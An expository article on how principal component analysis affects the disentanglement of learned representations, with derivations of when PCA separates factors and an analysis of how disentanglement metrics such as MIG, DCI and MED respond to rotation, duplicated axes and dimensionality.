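# Does PCA preserve or destroy the disentanglement of a learned representation?

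## What are disentanglement and principal component analysis?

Disentanglement is a property of the codes, or lists of numbers, that machine-learning models compute for their inputs. A code is disentangled when each number tracks a single underlying feature of the input, such as the position of an object in a photograph, and does not change when the other features do. Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a statistical method that replaces a list of correlated numbers with uncorrelated ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. Researchers often keep only the first few of these new numbers. They regularly apply PCA to a model's codes before they plot, inspect or score them.

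### Factors, representations and axes

Suppose a program draws a disc on a black background. Three numbers determine each picture: the disc's horizontal position, its size, and its colour on a scale from red to yellow. These are the factors, the underlying variables that generate the data. We write them as a vector v with K entries, so K = 3 for the disc.

Test datasets are built the same way. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) has 737,280 images, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. It lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white. Each image comes with its factor values, so researchers can check what a model has learned.

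The model receives only the pixels of each image, 64 by 64 of them in dSprites, and computes from them a representation, a vector z of D numbers. Each image is thus a point in a D-dimensional space, with one axis for each number. The model does not have to encode position on one axis and size on another. It may spread position over forty axes, or use a single axis for a blend of size and colour.

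### When a representation is disentangled

A representation is disentangled, or axis-aligned, when each axis responds to at most one factor. This wording follows *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). Their ideal code consists of the factors, reordered and rescaled, plus any number of dead axes that carry no information about the factors. This definition allows one factor to occupy several axes, which Eastwood and Williams measure with a separate score called completeness.

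*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives a small example of ideal disentanglement, in which the first axis equals twice the third factor, the second axis equals minus the first factor, and the third axis equals half the second factor. The order, sign and scale have changed, but each axis still corresponds to a single factor.

Earlier work used "disentanglement" to mean finding statistically independent factors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes a later shift towards definitions based on recovering the true factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The difference matters for PCA, whose output is uncorrelated, a weaker condition than independence. Even independent axes need not line up with meaningful variables, as *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*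 (2026) points out. For example, if two independent factors have the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, their sum and difference are also independent, even though each mixes both factors.

*Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) questions axis alignment as a goal, arguing that it fails for artistic images, where style and content interact non-linearly. This objection is fair for paintings but much weaker for data like the disc pictures, where the factors are few and known.

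### Two weaker properties

Many representations are not axis-aligned but still encode the factors in an orderly way. The simplest case is z = Av, with v and z both measured from their averages. The mixing matrix A has D rows and K columns, and column j is the direction in which z moves when factor j rises and the other factors stay fixed. If no column is a weighted sum of the others, each factor equals some weighted sum of the coordinates of z. The factors are then linearly encoded, whether or not any single axis matches any of them.

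A stricter property is that the factor directions, which are the columns of A, are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Alignment is stricter still and requires each row of A to have at most one non-zero entry.

*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the differences with circles that vary in size and shade. We can also use the disc, varying only its horizontal position p and its size s, each from −1 to 1. The representation has two axes, z₁ and z₂, and we plot one point for every possible picture.

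| Layout | z₁ | z₂ | Shape that the points fill | Position equals | Size equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | p | s | upright square | z₁ | z₂ |
| Rotated | 0.71p − 0.71s | 0.71p + 0.71s | square standing on a corner | 0.71(z₁ + z₂) | 0.71(z₂ − z₁) |
| Slanted | p + 0.5s | s | leaning parallelogram | z₁ − 0.5z₂ | z₂ |

All three layouts encode both factors linearly, as the last two columns show. In the rotated layout, the factor directions are still perpendicular but run along the diagonals, so a change in size alone shifts both coordinates. In the slanted layout, the two directions meet at about 63 degrees, and z₂ depends only on size, while z₁ depends on both factors.

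For linear encodings, alignment implies orthogonal directions, and orthogonal directions imply that a weighted sum can recover each factor. Neither converse holds. These implications can fail for non-linear encodings. For example, an axis equal to the cube of the disc's size is aligned because it responds to only one factor, but no weighted sum can recover the size from it.

The rotated layout occurs in practice. In *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*, Hristov trained a variational autoencoder on images of an ellipse that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Across ten training runs, the ellipse's positions still formed a square when plotted on the two most informative axes, but the square was often rotated. When it was, moving along either axis shifted the ellipse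 both horizontally and vertically. Hristov calls this representation disentangled but unaligned, though under the definition above it is not disentangled.

Whether rotating a representation matters depends on how it is used. Geyer and colleagues argue that a rotated space serves later prediction tasks just as well as an aligned one. Across six datasets and six kinds of model, their orthogonality-based measures correlated more strongly with performance on such tasks than the usual disentanglement scores did. We would expect this for a predictor that uses all the axes at once, since it only has to learn different weights. But a rotated space is much harder to interpret for a person who examines the axes one at a time, and it counts as completely entangled under the standard disentanglement scores.

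### Rotations and signed permutations

A rotation turns the aligned layout into the rotated one. It is a change of axes z → Qz, where the matrix Q is orthogonal, meaning QᵀQ = I. Orthogonal matrices also include mirror images, and "rotation" here covers those too. A rotation preserves all distances and angles. It also preserves linear encoding, because (Qw)ᵀ(Qz) = wᵀz, so if the weights w recover a factor from z, the weights Qw recover it from Qz.

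Rotating a representation can destroy the alignment between its axes and the attributes they encode. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, start from an ideal representation of faces, with one axis each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first axis is 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length, and the other two axes are similar blends. A decoder could still rebuild the faces exactly as well as before, but no axis corresponds to a single attribute.

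A rotation keeps a representation disentangled if it only reorders the axes and flips some of their signs. Such a rotation is called a signed permutation. *DCI-ES* (2022) defines a signed permutation as a matrix that becomes a permutation matrix when you take the absolute value of every entry, so each row and each column contains a single 1 or −1 and otherwise zeros. For example, a quarter turn of the upright square swaps the axes of position and size and flips the sign of one of them, but each factor still has its own axis. When a representation has exactly as many axes as factors and encodes every factor, signed permutations are the only rotations that keep it disentangled.

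### PCA step by step

Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933) developed PCA. The steps below apply it to the representations z of n inputs.

1. Centre the data. Compute the average representation m and subtract it from every z.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S, a D-by-D table. Entry (i, j) is the sum over all inputs of centred axis i times centred axis j, divided by n − 1. The diagonal holds the variance of each axis, and the other entries show how pairs of axes vary together.
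3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the unit vectors u for which Su = λu. There are D of them at right angles to one another, and they are the principal directions. Sort them by λ, largest first.
4. Project each centred point onto these directions. With the directions as the columns of a matrix U, the result is y = Uᵀ(z − m). Its entries are the component scores, and they form the new axes.
5. Truncate, if a shorter vector is the aim: keep the first k scores and drop the rest.

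Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the eigenvectors by maximising variance. The variance of the data along a unit vector u is uᵀSu, where S is the covariance matrix. Maximising this over all unit vectors leads to the equation Su = λu, and the variance along the solution is λ. Each later direction solves the same problem, with the added condition that its scores be uncorrelated with those of all earlier directions. The sign of every direction is arbitrary, since −u satisfies the equation whenever u does.

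Suppose two axes each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3. The first principal direction is the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with variance 8, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with variance 2. A point that lies 3 above average on the first axis and 1 above average on the second has scores of 2.83 and 1.41. Its distance from the average is √10 on either set of axes, because steps 1 to 4 only shift and rotate the data. Only truncation discards information. Keeping just the first score retains 8 of the 10 units of variance, or 80%.

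Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of the total variance as a common but subjective cut-off for deciding how many components to keep. In their example of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, the first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. The first is a weighted average of all nine measurements and represents overall size. The second contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. The components have a natural meaning here, but people who knew what the nine measurements were supplied the palaeontological interpretation afterwards.

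Some pipelines add whitening, which transforms the data so that the axes are uncorrelated and each have variance one. PCA whitening divides each component score by its standard deviation, √λ. The point with scores 2.83 and 1.41 moves to (1, 1). Unlike a rotation, this changes the distances between points. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, stress that infinitely many transformations whiten the same data, because rotating whitened data keeps the axes uncorrelated with variance one. Requiring uncorrelated axes of equal variance is therefore not enough to identify the axes that match the factors.

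### Why researchers reduce representations, and what PCA leaves out

A representation may be shortened because it is too large to inspect by eye. Modern image encoders often output a thousand numbers or more, while the standard test datasets have ten factors or fewer, and a plot has room for only two or three axes. Shortening can also help when comparing models, since some disentanglement scores favour long vectors and others favour short ones. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) cut 1000 axes to ten for this purpose, and its appendix raised the question of what PCA does to disentanglement.

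PCA suits such work because it is unsupervised, meaning it needs no factor labels, which real data seldom have. The lack of labels also limits PCA. Steps 1 to 5 use only the mean and covariance of z, so the factors can affect the result only through the variance they cause.

Variance is a poor guide to importance, partly because it depends on units. In *Principal Component Analysis*, Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023) analyse five indicators of well-being for 149 countries. Life expectancy, measured in years, would have dominated the result because its numbers are larger, so they first rescale every indicator to variance one. Even then, the first component blends four indicators: social support, life expectancy, freedom of choice and, with a negative weight, corruption. This component is a sensible summary of what the four have in common, but it does not separate them.

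Eastwood and Williams found a similar result when they ran PCA directly on rendered images of a teapot with five independent factors, two for the viewing angle and three for colour. The first component score carried information about almost all of the factors. But raw pixels are a hard case, because they change in a strongly non-linear way when the teapot turns. A trained encoder may already have removed much of that non-linearity, and PCA would then start from factors that are linearly encoded or even aligned.

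For representations of that kind, expectations about PCA conflict. Hristov suggests that an extra PCA step "could be all one needs" to turn a rotated square upright, though the post does not test the idea. But the face example of Rolínek and colleagues shows that a rotation can completely scramble disentangled axes, and PCA chooses its rotation by variance alone. Because disentanglement depends on the axes, PCA could keep each factor on its own axis, move it off that axis, or give it its own axis for the first time.

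## What does PCA do to the axes of a representation?

PCA's component scores are weighted sums of the old axes, so *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* describes PCA as a step that might destroy existing disentanglement, or enhance it if the old axes are linear mixtures of the factors. When the factors are uncorrelated and linearly encoded, it follows algebraically that PCA can give every factor its own component only if the factor directions are at right angles, and that it does so reliably only if the factors contribute different amounts of variance.

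The derivation below is our own and uses only standard linear algebra. Its core matches a result that Rolínek and colleagues proved about decoders.

### From factors to component scores

We assume the linear encoding z = Av from the previous section, with linearly independent columns in A and uncorrelated factors. The factors' covariance matrix L is then diagonal, and its diagonal entries ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the factor variances. The factors in the full dSprites dataset are exactly uncorrelated because the dataset contains every combination of factor values once.

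1. Standardise the factors. Divide each factor by its standard deviation to get a vector f, whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance one. Then z = Bf, where B = A√L. Column j of B is column j of A multiplied by √ℓⱼ.
2. Factorise B. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation: B = UΣWᵀ. The K columns of U are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Σ is diagonal, with positive entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ when B has k = K columns. W is a K-by-K orthogonal matrix.
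3. Compute the covariance matrix of z. Since f has covariance I, this is S = BBᵀ = UΣWᵀWΣUᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ. Hence Suᵢ = σᵢ²uᵢ for each column uᵢ of U. These columns are the principal directions, and their variances are σᵢ². If D is larger than K, the remaining directions have zero variance.
4. Project z onto the principal directions. The scores are y = Uᵀz = UᵀUΣWᵀf = ΣWᵀf.

Score i is therefore σᵢ times a weighted sum of the standardised factors, with the weights in column i of W. Entry (j, i) of W is also the correlation between factor j and score i. The squares of the entries in a column add up to one, so each square is the share of the score's variance that comes from the corresponding factor. For example, if a column has entries 0.8 and 0.6, 64% of the score's variance comes from one factor and 36% from the other.

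A score depends on a single factor only if its column of W has a single non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Two columns cannot have that entry in the same row, because the columns of W are at right angles. So every score depends on exactly one factor if and only if W is a signed permutation matrix.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a representation has two axes, each equal to one factor, and the factors have variances 4 and 1. The table lists each matrix row by row.

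| Matrix | What it holds | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | factor directions, as columns | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| L | factor variances | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B = A√L | directions scaled by standard deviation | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| S = BBᵀ | covariance of the representation | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| U | principal directions, as columns | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Σ | standard deviations of the scores | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
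| W | correlations of factors (rows) with scores (columns) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

An input with factor values 2 and −1 has the representation (2, −1) and the standardised factors (1, −1). Its scores are ΣWᵀf = (2, −1), so PCA leaves the representation unchanged, though some software would flip the sign of a score.

If the variances were 1 and 4 instead, PCA would list the second axis first. U and W would both have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the same input would have scores (−1, 2). The scores would still be weighted sums of the axes, but with weights of 0 and 1.

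### The condition on the factor directions

To find out when W is a signed permutation, multiply B by its transpose in the other order:

BᵀB = WΣUᵀUΣWᵀ = WΣ²Wᵀ.

The K-by-K matrix BᵀB describes how the factor directions relate to one another. Its (j, k) entry is √(ℓⱼℓₖ) times the dot product of aⱼ and aₖ, where aⱼ is column j of A. The diagonal entries are cⱼ = ℓⱼ|aⱼ|², the variance of factor j times the squared length of its column. We call cⱼ the contribution of factor j because the cⱼ add up to the total variance of the representation.

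Suppose first that PCA has separated the factors, so that W is a signed permutation. Then WΣ²Wᵀ is diagonal, with the diagonal entries of Σ² reordered, and the signs cancel because each one occurs twice. BᵀB is therefore diagonal too. Since the factor variances are nonzero, the dot product of any two factor directions must be zero, so PCA can separate the factors only if their directions are orthogonal.

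For the converse, suppose that the factor directions are orthogonal and that all the contributions differ. BᵀB is now a diagonal matrix C with entries c₁, c₂ and so on. Multiplying C = WΣ²Wᵀ by W on the right gives CW = WΣ². For entry (j, i), this equation reads

(cⱼ − σᵢ²) × Wⱼᵢ = 0.

Because the contributions all differ, at most one can equal σᵢ². Every other entry in column i of W must be zero. The column has unit length, so its remaining entry is 1 or −1, and W is a signed permutation matrix.

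Rolínek and colleagues prove the same equivalence for any matrix with more rows than columns and distinct, non-zero singular values (the entries of Σ). They apply it to the decoder of an autoencoder, which maps a code to an image. If we apply it to B instead, the equivalence becomes a statement about factors and representations.

The slanted layout in the previous section fails this test because its factor directions, (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), have a dot product of 0.5. PCA therefore mixes position and size whatever their variances are. The rotated layout has orthogonal directions, so PCA turns it upright if the two contributions differ.

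The argument also works for one factor at a time. If aⱼ is orthogonal to every other factor direction, then Saⱼ = cⱼaⱼ, so aⱼ is a principal direction. Factor j then gets its own score, provided that no other component has variance cⱼ. This holds even if PCA mixes the other factors with one another.

### Why the contributions must differ

If two factors have orthogonal directions but equal contributions c, every unit vector u in the plane of those directions satisfies Su = cu. The solution that separates the factors explains the same variance as infinitely many others that mix them, so which one PCA returns depends on the software. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a square filled evenly with points, which has the same variance along every line through its centre.

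A factor's contribution depends on both its variance and the length of its column in A. An encoder can give one factor a longer column than another, so their contributions can differ even when their variances are equal. Factors with unequal variances can also tie, since a variance of 4 with a column of length 1 contributes as much as a variance of 1 with a column of length 2.

Papers on PCA routinely assume that the variances are distinct. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) do so in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* to make the components unique up to sign. *Multi-context principal component analysis* (2026) describes ordinary PCA as unique up to sign and order, except on a set of measure zero. Exact ties therefore almost never occur in continuous data.

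Near-ties are a more practical concern, because factors that are independent in principle usually show a small correlation in a finite sample. Suppose two axes have measured variances a and b, with a larger than b, and covariance c. The first principal direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b).

With 400 inputs, a chance correlation of 0.05 is typical. If the variances are 4 and 1, this correlation turns the principal directions by about 2 degrees, which hardly matters. If the variances are 1.05 and 1, it turns them by about 32 degrees, and each score mixes both factors substantially. A gap between the variances therefore keeps the factors separate only if it is large compared with the chance covariance.

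The result also depends on using PCA itself, not any linear compression with the same reconstruction error. Bao and colleagues study linear autoencoders, which compress data with one matrix and rebuild it with another. Without an extra penalty, training finds the subspace that the leading components span but not the components themselves, because the second matrix can undo any invertible change of axes in the compressed space. They found that even with penalties that single out the principal directions, ordinary gradient descent reached the right subspace quickly but took much longer to reach the right rotation. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the axes are the principal ones.

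### Axes that already match the factors

For aligned representations, a simpler argument works without the matrix A. Suppose the factors are statistically independent and each axis i is a function gᵢ of a different factor. Functions of independent variables are independent, so any two axes have zero covariance. As NIST's *Principal Components* notes, variables are uncorrelated exactly when their covariance matrix is diagonal.

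The coordinate axes are eigenvectors of a diagonal covariance matrix. If the variances on the diagonal all differ, they are the only eigenvectors, up to scaling. PCA can then only sort the axes by variance and perhaps flip their signs, which is a signed permutation. PCA therefore does not necessarily mix factors, even though it takes linear combinations.

The functions gᵢ can be as non-linear as we like. If one axis holds the cube of the disc's size and another the exponential of its position, PCA still does not mix them. But the factors need to be independent, not just uncorrelated. For example, if v₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and v₂ = v₁², the factors are uncorrelated because positive and negative values of v₁ cancel out. If one axis holds v₁² and the other holds v₂, however, the axes are perfectly correlated, and PCA will combine them.

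A disentangled representation may also spread one factor over several axes. For example, two axes may hold p and p³, which are strongly correlated and depend only on the position p. The covariance matrix then consists of blocks, one for each factor, with zeros everywhere else. If no two blocks share an eigenvalue, each principal direction lies within a single block. PCA may mix p with p³, but it does not mix either with size, so each score still depends on only one factor.

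Ties within a block are harmless for the same reason. An encoder might represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which have equal variances if all angles are equally common. PCA may rotate this pair arbitrarily, but both new axes still depend on the angle alone.

Rescaling every axis to variance one before PCA can undo this protection, and Jolliffe and Cadima note that some statistical software does this by default. In an aligned representation with one axis per independent factor, rescaling gives all the principal components equal variance. With only two axes, a then equals b in the formula above, and any non-zero chance correlation sets the principal directions at exactly 45 degrees to the axes.

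### Noise, and what the covariance leaves open

Real representations also vary for reasons unrelated to the chosen factors. The simplest model is z = Av + e, where the noise e is uncorrelated with the factors and has the same variance τ² in every direction. The covariance matrix becomes UΣ²Uᵀ + τ²I. Adding τ²I raises every eigenvalue by τ² but does not change the eigenvectors, so the condition for separating the factors stays the same.

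Noise makes the scores less precise. In the example with variances 4 and 1, adding noise of variance 1 raises the score variances to 5 and 2. Each score still tracks one factor, but its correlation with that factor falls from 1 to 0.89 for the first score and 0.71 for the second. The gap between the variances is still 3, but chance covariances in a finite sample tend to be larger than they were without the noise.

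Noise that differs between axes can rotate the principal directions. Suppose the two factors lie along the diagonals, as in the rotated layout, again with variances 4 and 1. Without noise, the first principal direction is at 45 degrees to the first axis and matches the stronger factor. Adding noise of variance 3 to the first axis alone reduces the angle to 22.5 degrees, and both scores become mixtures of the factors. A representation with one factor per axis is safer because independent noise on each axis keeps the covariance matrix diagonal, so PCA can mix the factors only if the noise makes their axes' variances equal.

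*Probabilistic principal component analysis* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) shows how to find the principal directions by fitting a probability model to the data. The model assumes Gaussian hidden variables and equal noise in every direction. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) classes this model as a special case of factor analysis, an older method that allows more general noise.

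This model also shows that PCA cannot detect a rotation of the factors. W cancelled out when we computed S, so replacing B with BR, for any rotation R, gives the same covariance matrix. With Gaussian factors and noise, the mean and covariance describe the data completely, so no amount of data can determine R. *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019) demonstrates this by fitting the model from 1000 starting points and getting solutions that are rotated copies of one another. Classical PCA picks one rotation by convention. The orthogonality of the factor directions is therefore the researcher's assumption, which the principal directions cannot confirm.

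*Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (Galperin and Köthe, 2025) can therefore describe PCA as a disentangling method for Gaussian data. Uncorrelated Gaussian scores are independent whatever W is, and the principal directions are orthogonal by construction. The paper's metrics measure these properties without factor labels, and its stated scope excludes recovering the true factors. But independent scores can still mix the true factors, as the Gaussian sum and difference in the previous section do.

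### Where the linear model stops applying

Correlated factors violate the assumption that L is diagonal. PCA scores are always uncorrelated, so two correlated factors can never each have their own score, even if each has its own axis in the original representation.

The condition must also fail when a representation encodes more factors than it has axes, because a D-dimensional space can contain at most D mutually orthogonal directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect this in the internal activations of neural networks. They add that the features often correlate or partly overlap, whereas PCA forces its directions to be orthogonal. In a benchmark they cite, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. These objections are weaker for simple test images with a handful of independent factors, but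 those factors may still have slanted directions.

Dropping components adds a separate risk, since a perfectly separated factor disappears if its score is among those discarded.

Finally, an encoder may mix factors non-linearly. Let v₁ and v₂ be independent, with v₁ distributed symmetrically around zero, and let the axes be z₁ = v₁ and z₂ = v₂ + v₁². The axes have zero covariance, so if their variances differ, PCA leaves them as they are, and z₂ still mixes both factors.

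## Which scores can compare a representation before and after PCA?

When factors are uncorrelated and linearly encoded, the correlations in W show directly whether PCA has separated them. Trained networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, so researchers compute a disentanglement score from test images with known factor values. That score may change after PCA even if disentanglement does not, because PCA changes the axes, truncation reduces their number, and most scores depend on both.

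### How the scores work

Several scores use mutual information, I(zᵢ; vⱼ), which measures how much knowing axis i reduces the uncertainty about factor j. The total uncertainty is the factor's entropy, H(vⱼ), so an axis that determines the factor completely has I(zᵢ; vⱼ) = H(vⱼ). *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) estimates mutual information from 10,000 images by sorting the values of each axis into 20 bins and counting how often each bin occurs with each factor value.

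The mutual information gap, or MIG, compares the two most informative axes for each factor:

MIG = average over factors j of [I(best axis; vⱼ) − I(second-best axis; vⱼ)] / H(vⱼ).

MIG is 1 when each factor has one axis that determines it and no other axis has information about it. This property is called completeness, and a representation can have it without being disentangled. For example, suppose v₁ and v₂ are digits from 0 to 9, z₁ = 10v₁ + v₂, and z₂ is constant. If each value of z₁ has its own bin, z₁ determines both factors and MIG is 1, even though z₁ mixes them. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) therefore classes MIG as a measure of compactness, its word for completeness, and uses "modularity" for what we call disentanglement.

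The DCI framework of Eastwood and Williams scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. It first fits a model to predict each factor from all the axes, such as a random forest or a lasso (a linear regression that sets weak weights to zero). From this model it gets Gᵢⱼ, the importance of axis i in predicting factor j. DCI disentanglement is then computed from these importances in three steps.

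1. Divide the importances of each axis by their sum: qᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ / Σₖ Gᵢₖ.
2. Score each axis by dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base K. The result is 1 if the axis matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K.
3. Average the dᵢ, weighting each axis by its share of the total importance.

DCI completeness applies the same idea to each factor's importances across the axes, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

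MED, short for "mutual information based entropy disentanglement", follows the same three steps but needs no trained predictor. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* defines its importances as

Gᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ; vⱼ) / (sum of I(z; vⱼ) over all axes z).

Locatello and colleagues had already put mutual information into DCI's formula and called the result MIG-DCI Disentanglement. For one model with 1000 axes, MED took under 20 seconds, while DCI with boosted trees took more than 14 hours. For each factor, a variant called top-k MED keeps the k cleanest axes among those that mainly encode it, then computes MED on only the kept axes. This selection uses the factor labels, so comparing top-k MED with PCA, which uses no labels, is unfair.

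InfoMEC, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has three parts. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, describe them as modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). With Nᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ; vⱼ) / H(vⱼ), the formulas are:

- InfoM = (r − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where r is the average over axes of maxⱼ Nᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ.
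- InfoC = (s − 1/D) / (1 − 1/D), where s is the average over factors of maxᵢ Nᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Nᵢⱼ.
- InfoE is the average over factors of 1 − h(vⱼ given z) / h(vⱼ), where h is the prediction loss of a simple linear model with and without access to z.

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different axis so that the absolute correlations are as large as possible:

MCC = (1/K) × the maximum over pairings of Σⱼ |corr(vⱼ, paired axis)|.

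Linear-readout R² measures how well a weighted sum of all the axes predicts a factor. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the factor's variance, and researchers usually average it over factors.

Three older scores also appear in work on PCA. SAP resembles MIG but compares how well single axes predict a factor. The BetaVAE score measures how accurately a linear classifier can predict which factor has the same value in both images of a pair, given the differences between their codes. The FactorVAE score uses batches of images that share the value of one factor and measures how well the axis that varies least identifies that factor.

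### Rotated axes

Suppose two independent factors are fair coins with values 1 and −1. The table gives the ideal score for one axis per factor, for the same axes rotated by 45 degrees, and for the duplicated layout z = (v₁, v₁, v₂, v₂).

| Score | One axis per factor | Rotated by 45° | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MED | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| InfoM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
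| InfoC | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| InfoE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Linear R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the rotated layout, each axis is 0.71 times the sum or difference of the coins. It is zero half the time, which leaves both coins undetermined, and otherwise it determines both. Each axis has half a bit of information about each coin, so the gaps and the disentanglement scores are all zero. MCC is still 0.71 because each axis correlates equally with both coins, and this could easily be mistaken for partial disentanglement.

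An invertible linear change of axes does not affect linear R² or InfoE, because a linear model can undo it. This is exact for ordinary least squares but not for a lasso, whose penalty depends on the axes. Nelson and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern, using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a linear change of axes that makes the coordinates statistically independent. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered rooms, an ordinary autoencoder had an InfoM of 0.34 without ICA and 0.79 with it, while InfoE was 0.99 in both cases. The two sets of scores may come from separately selected models, so this is only a rough before-and-after comparison.

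Carbonneau and colleagues regard a score's sensitivity to rotation as a flaw, because a rotated representation keeps the factors independent. They would prefer a score that first finds the best rotation. But only a score that changes under rotation can show whether PCA has moved factors off their axes.

The BetaVAE score fails this requirement. It stayed perfect while Carbonneau and colleagues gradually mixed eight factors until every axis was an equal blend of two, because its classifier could still identify each factor from the pair of axes that changed least.

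### Duplicated axes

If the factors in the duplicated layout have variances 4 and 1 instead, the covariance matrix of z has two blocks, one with every entry equal to 4 and the other with every entry equal to 1. Its eigenvalues are 8, 2, 0 and 0. The two principal directions with non-zero variance are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), so the component scores are 1.41v₁ and 1.41v₂, up to sign. The other two components are differences between identical copies, so they are always zero.

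Keeping two components therefore loses nothing, and PCA merges the copies. MIG rises from 0 to its maximum of 1, and InfoC rises from 0.33 to 1. DCI disentanglement, MED and InfoM are 1 both before and after, because every axis tracks a single factor in both representations. Someone who looked only at MIG would wrongly conclude that PCA had created the disentanglement. If the two merged axes had equal variances, however, PCA could return them rotated by 45 degrees, which would leave MIG at 0.

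*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* extends the example to 1000 axes, with 500 copying each factor, and again obtains a MIG of 0 and a MED of 1. Carbonneau and colleagues computed scores for duplicated axes on simulated data. MIG was 0.0 whether each factor had two copies or four, so it did not distinguish mild duplication from severe. DCI disentanglement was 1.0 in both cases. DCI completeness with a random forest fell from 0.7 for two copies to 0.4 for four, but with a lasso it stayed at 1.0, because the lasso used one copy and discarded the rest. Whether DCI detects duplication can therefore depend on the predictor.

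Copies in a trained network would also be noisy. Suppose two axes each hold the same factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. Each axis then has a correlation of 0.71 with the factor. PCA averages the two axes, which raises the correlation to 0.82 and increases MCC. Linear R² is 0.67 before and after PCA, since a linear readout could already average the copies. The second component contains only noise and will affect some scores unless truncation removes it.

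### The number of axes

*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* compared an untrained network that outputs 1000 axes with a trained one that outputs ten. The trained network was a DIP-VAE-II, a variational autoencoder with a penalty on correlations between its axes. The scores for dSprites, out of 100, were:

| Network | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | DCI disentanglement | MED |
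|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1000 axes | 82.7 | 61.4 | 19.8 | 3.8 |
| Trained DIP-VAE-II, 10 axes | 81.5 | 58.6 | 12.3 | 14.7 |

The random network scored higher than the DIP-VAE-II on every metric except MED. Its lead on FactorVAE is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.6 between DIP-VAE-II training runs, and the DIP-VAE-II had the lowest DCI score of the six autoencoder methods in the benchmark. Even so, an untrained network should score far below a trained one. More axes give a classifier more chances to find one that happens to respond to a single factor.

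A constructed example in the appendix suggests how DCI can give a high score to a mostly mixed representation. Two axes hold one binary factor each, and the other D − 2 axes all hold the average of both. Suppose the boosted trees for each factor use only its clean axis and one randomly chosen mixed axis. With 1000 axes, the mixed axes used for the two factors will almost always be different, so each appears to encode only one factor. The expected DCI score is above 0.99, even though 998 axes mix the factors equally. MED gives all the axes equal weight here, and its score is 2/D, or 0.002. The appendix reports an MED score of 0.31 because it uses natural logarithms instead of base K.

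Simulations in *Who Guards the Guardians?* support this. For dense linear mixtures of five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 axes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. In a separate test with as many axes as factors, even moderate mixing brought it close to zero. DCI could therefore drop steeply if PCA cut 50 mixed axes to five that were still mixed, even though the factors were already entangled before PCA.

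Additional axes instead lower MIG, since the best axis is less likely to stand out when many others have similar information. In the 2022 comparison meant to show this, a random encoder with ten axes had a higher MIG on Shapes3D than a trained 1000-axis BYOL network. That result is hard to interpret because the paper's stated protocol reduces BYOL to ten axes by PCA before computing MIG.

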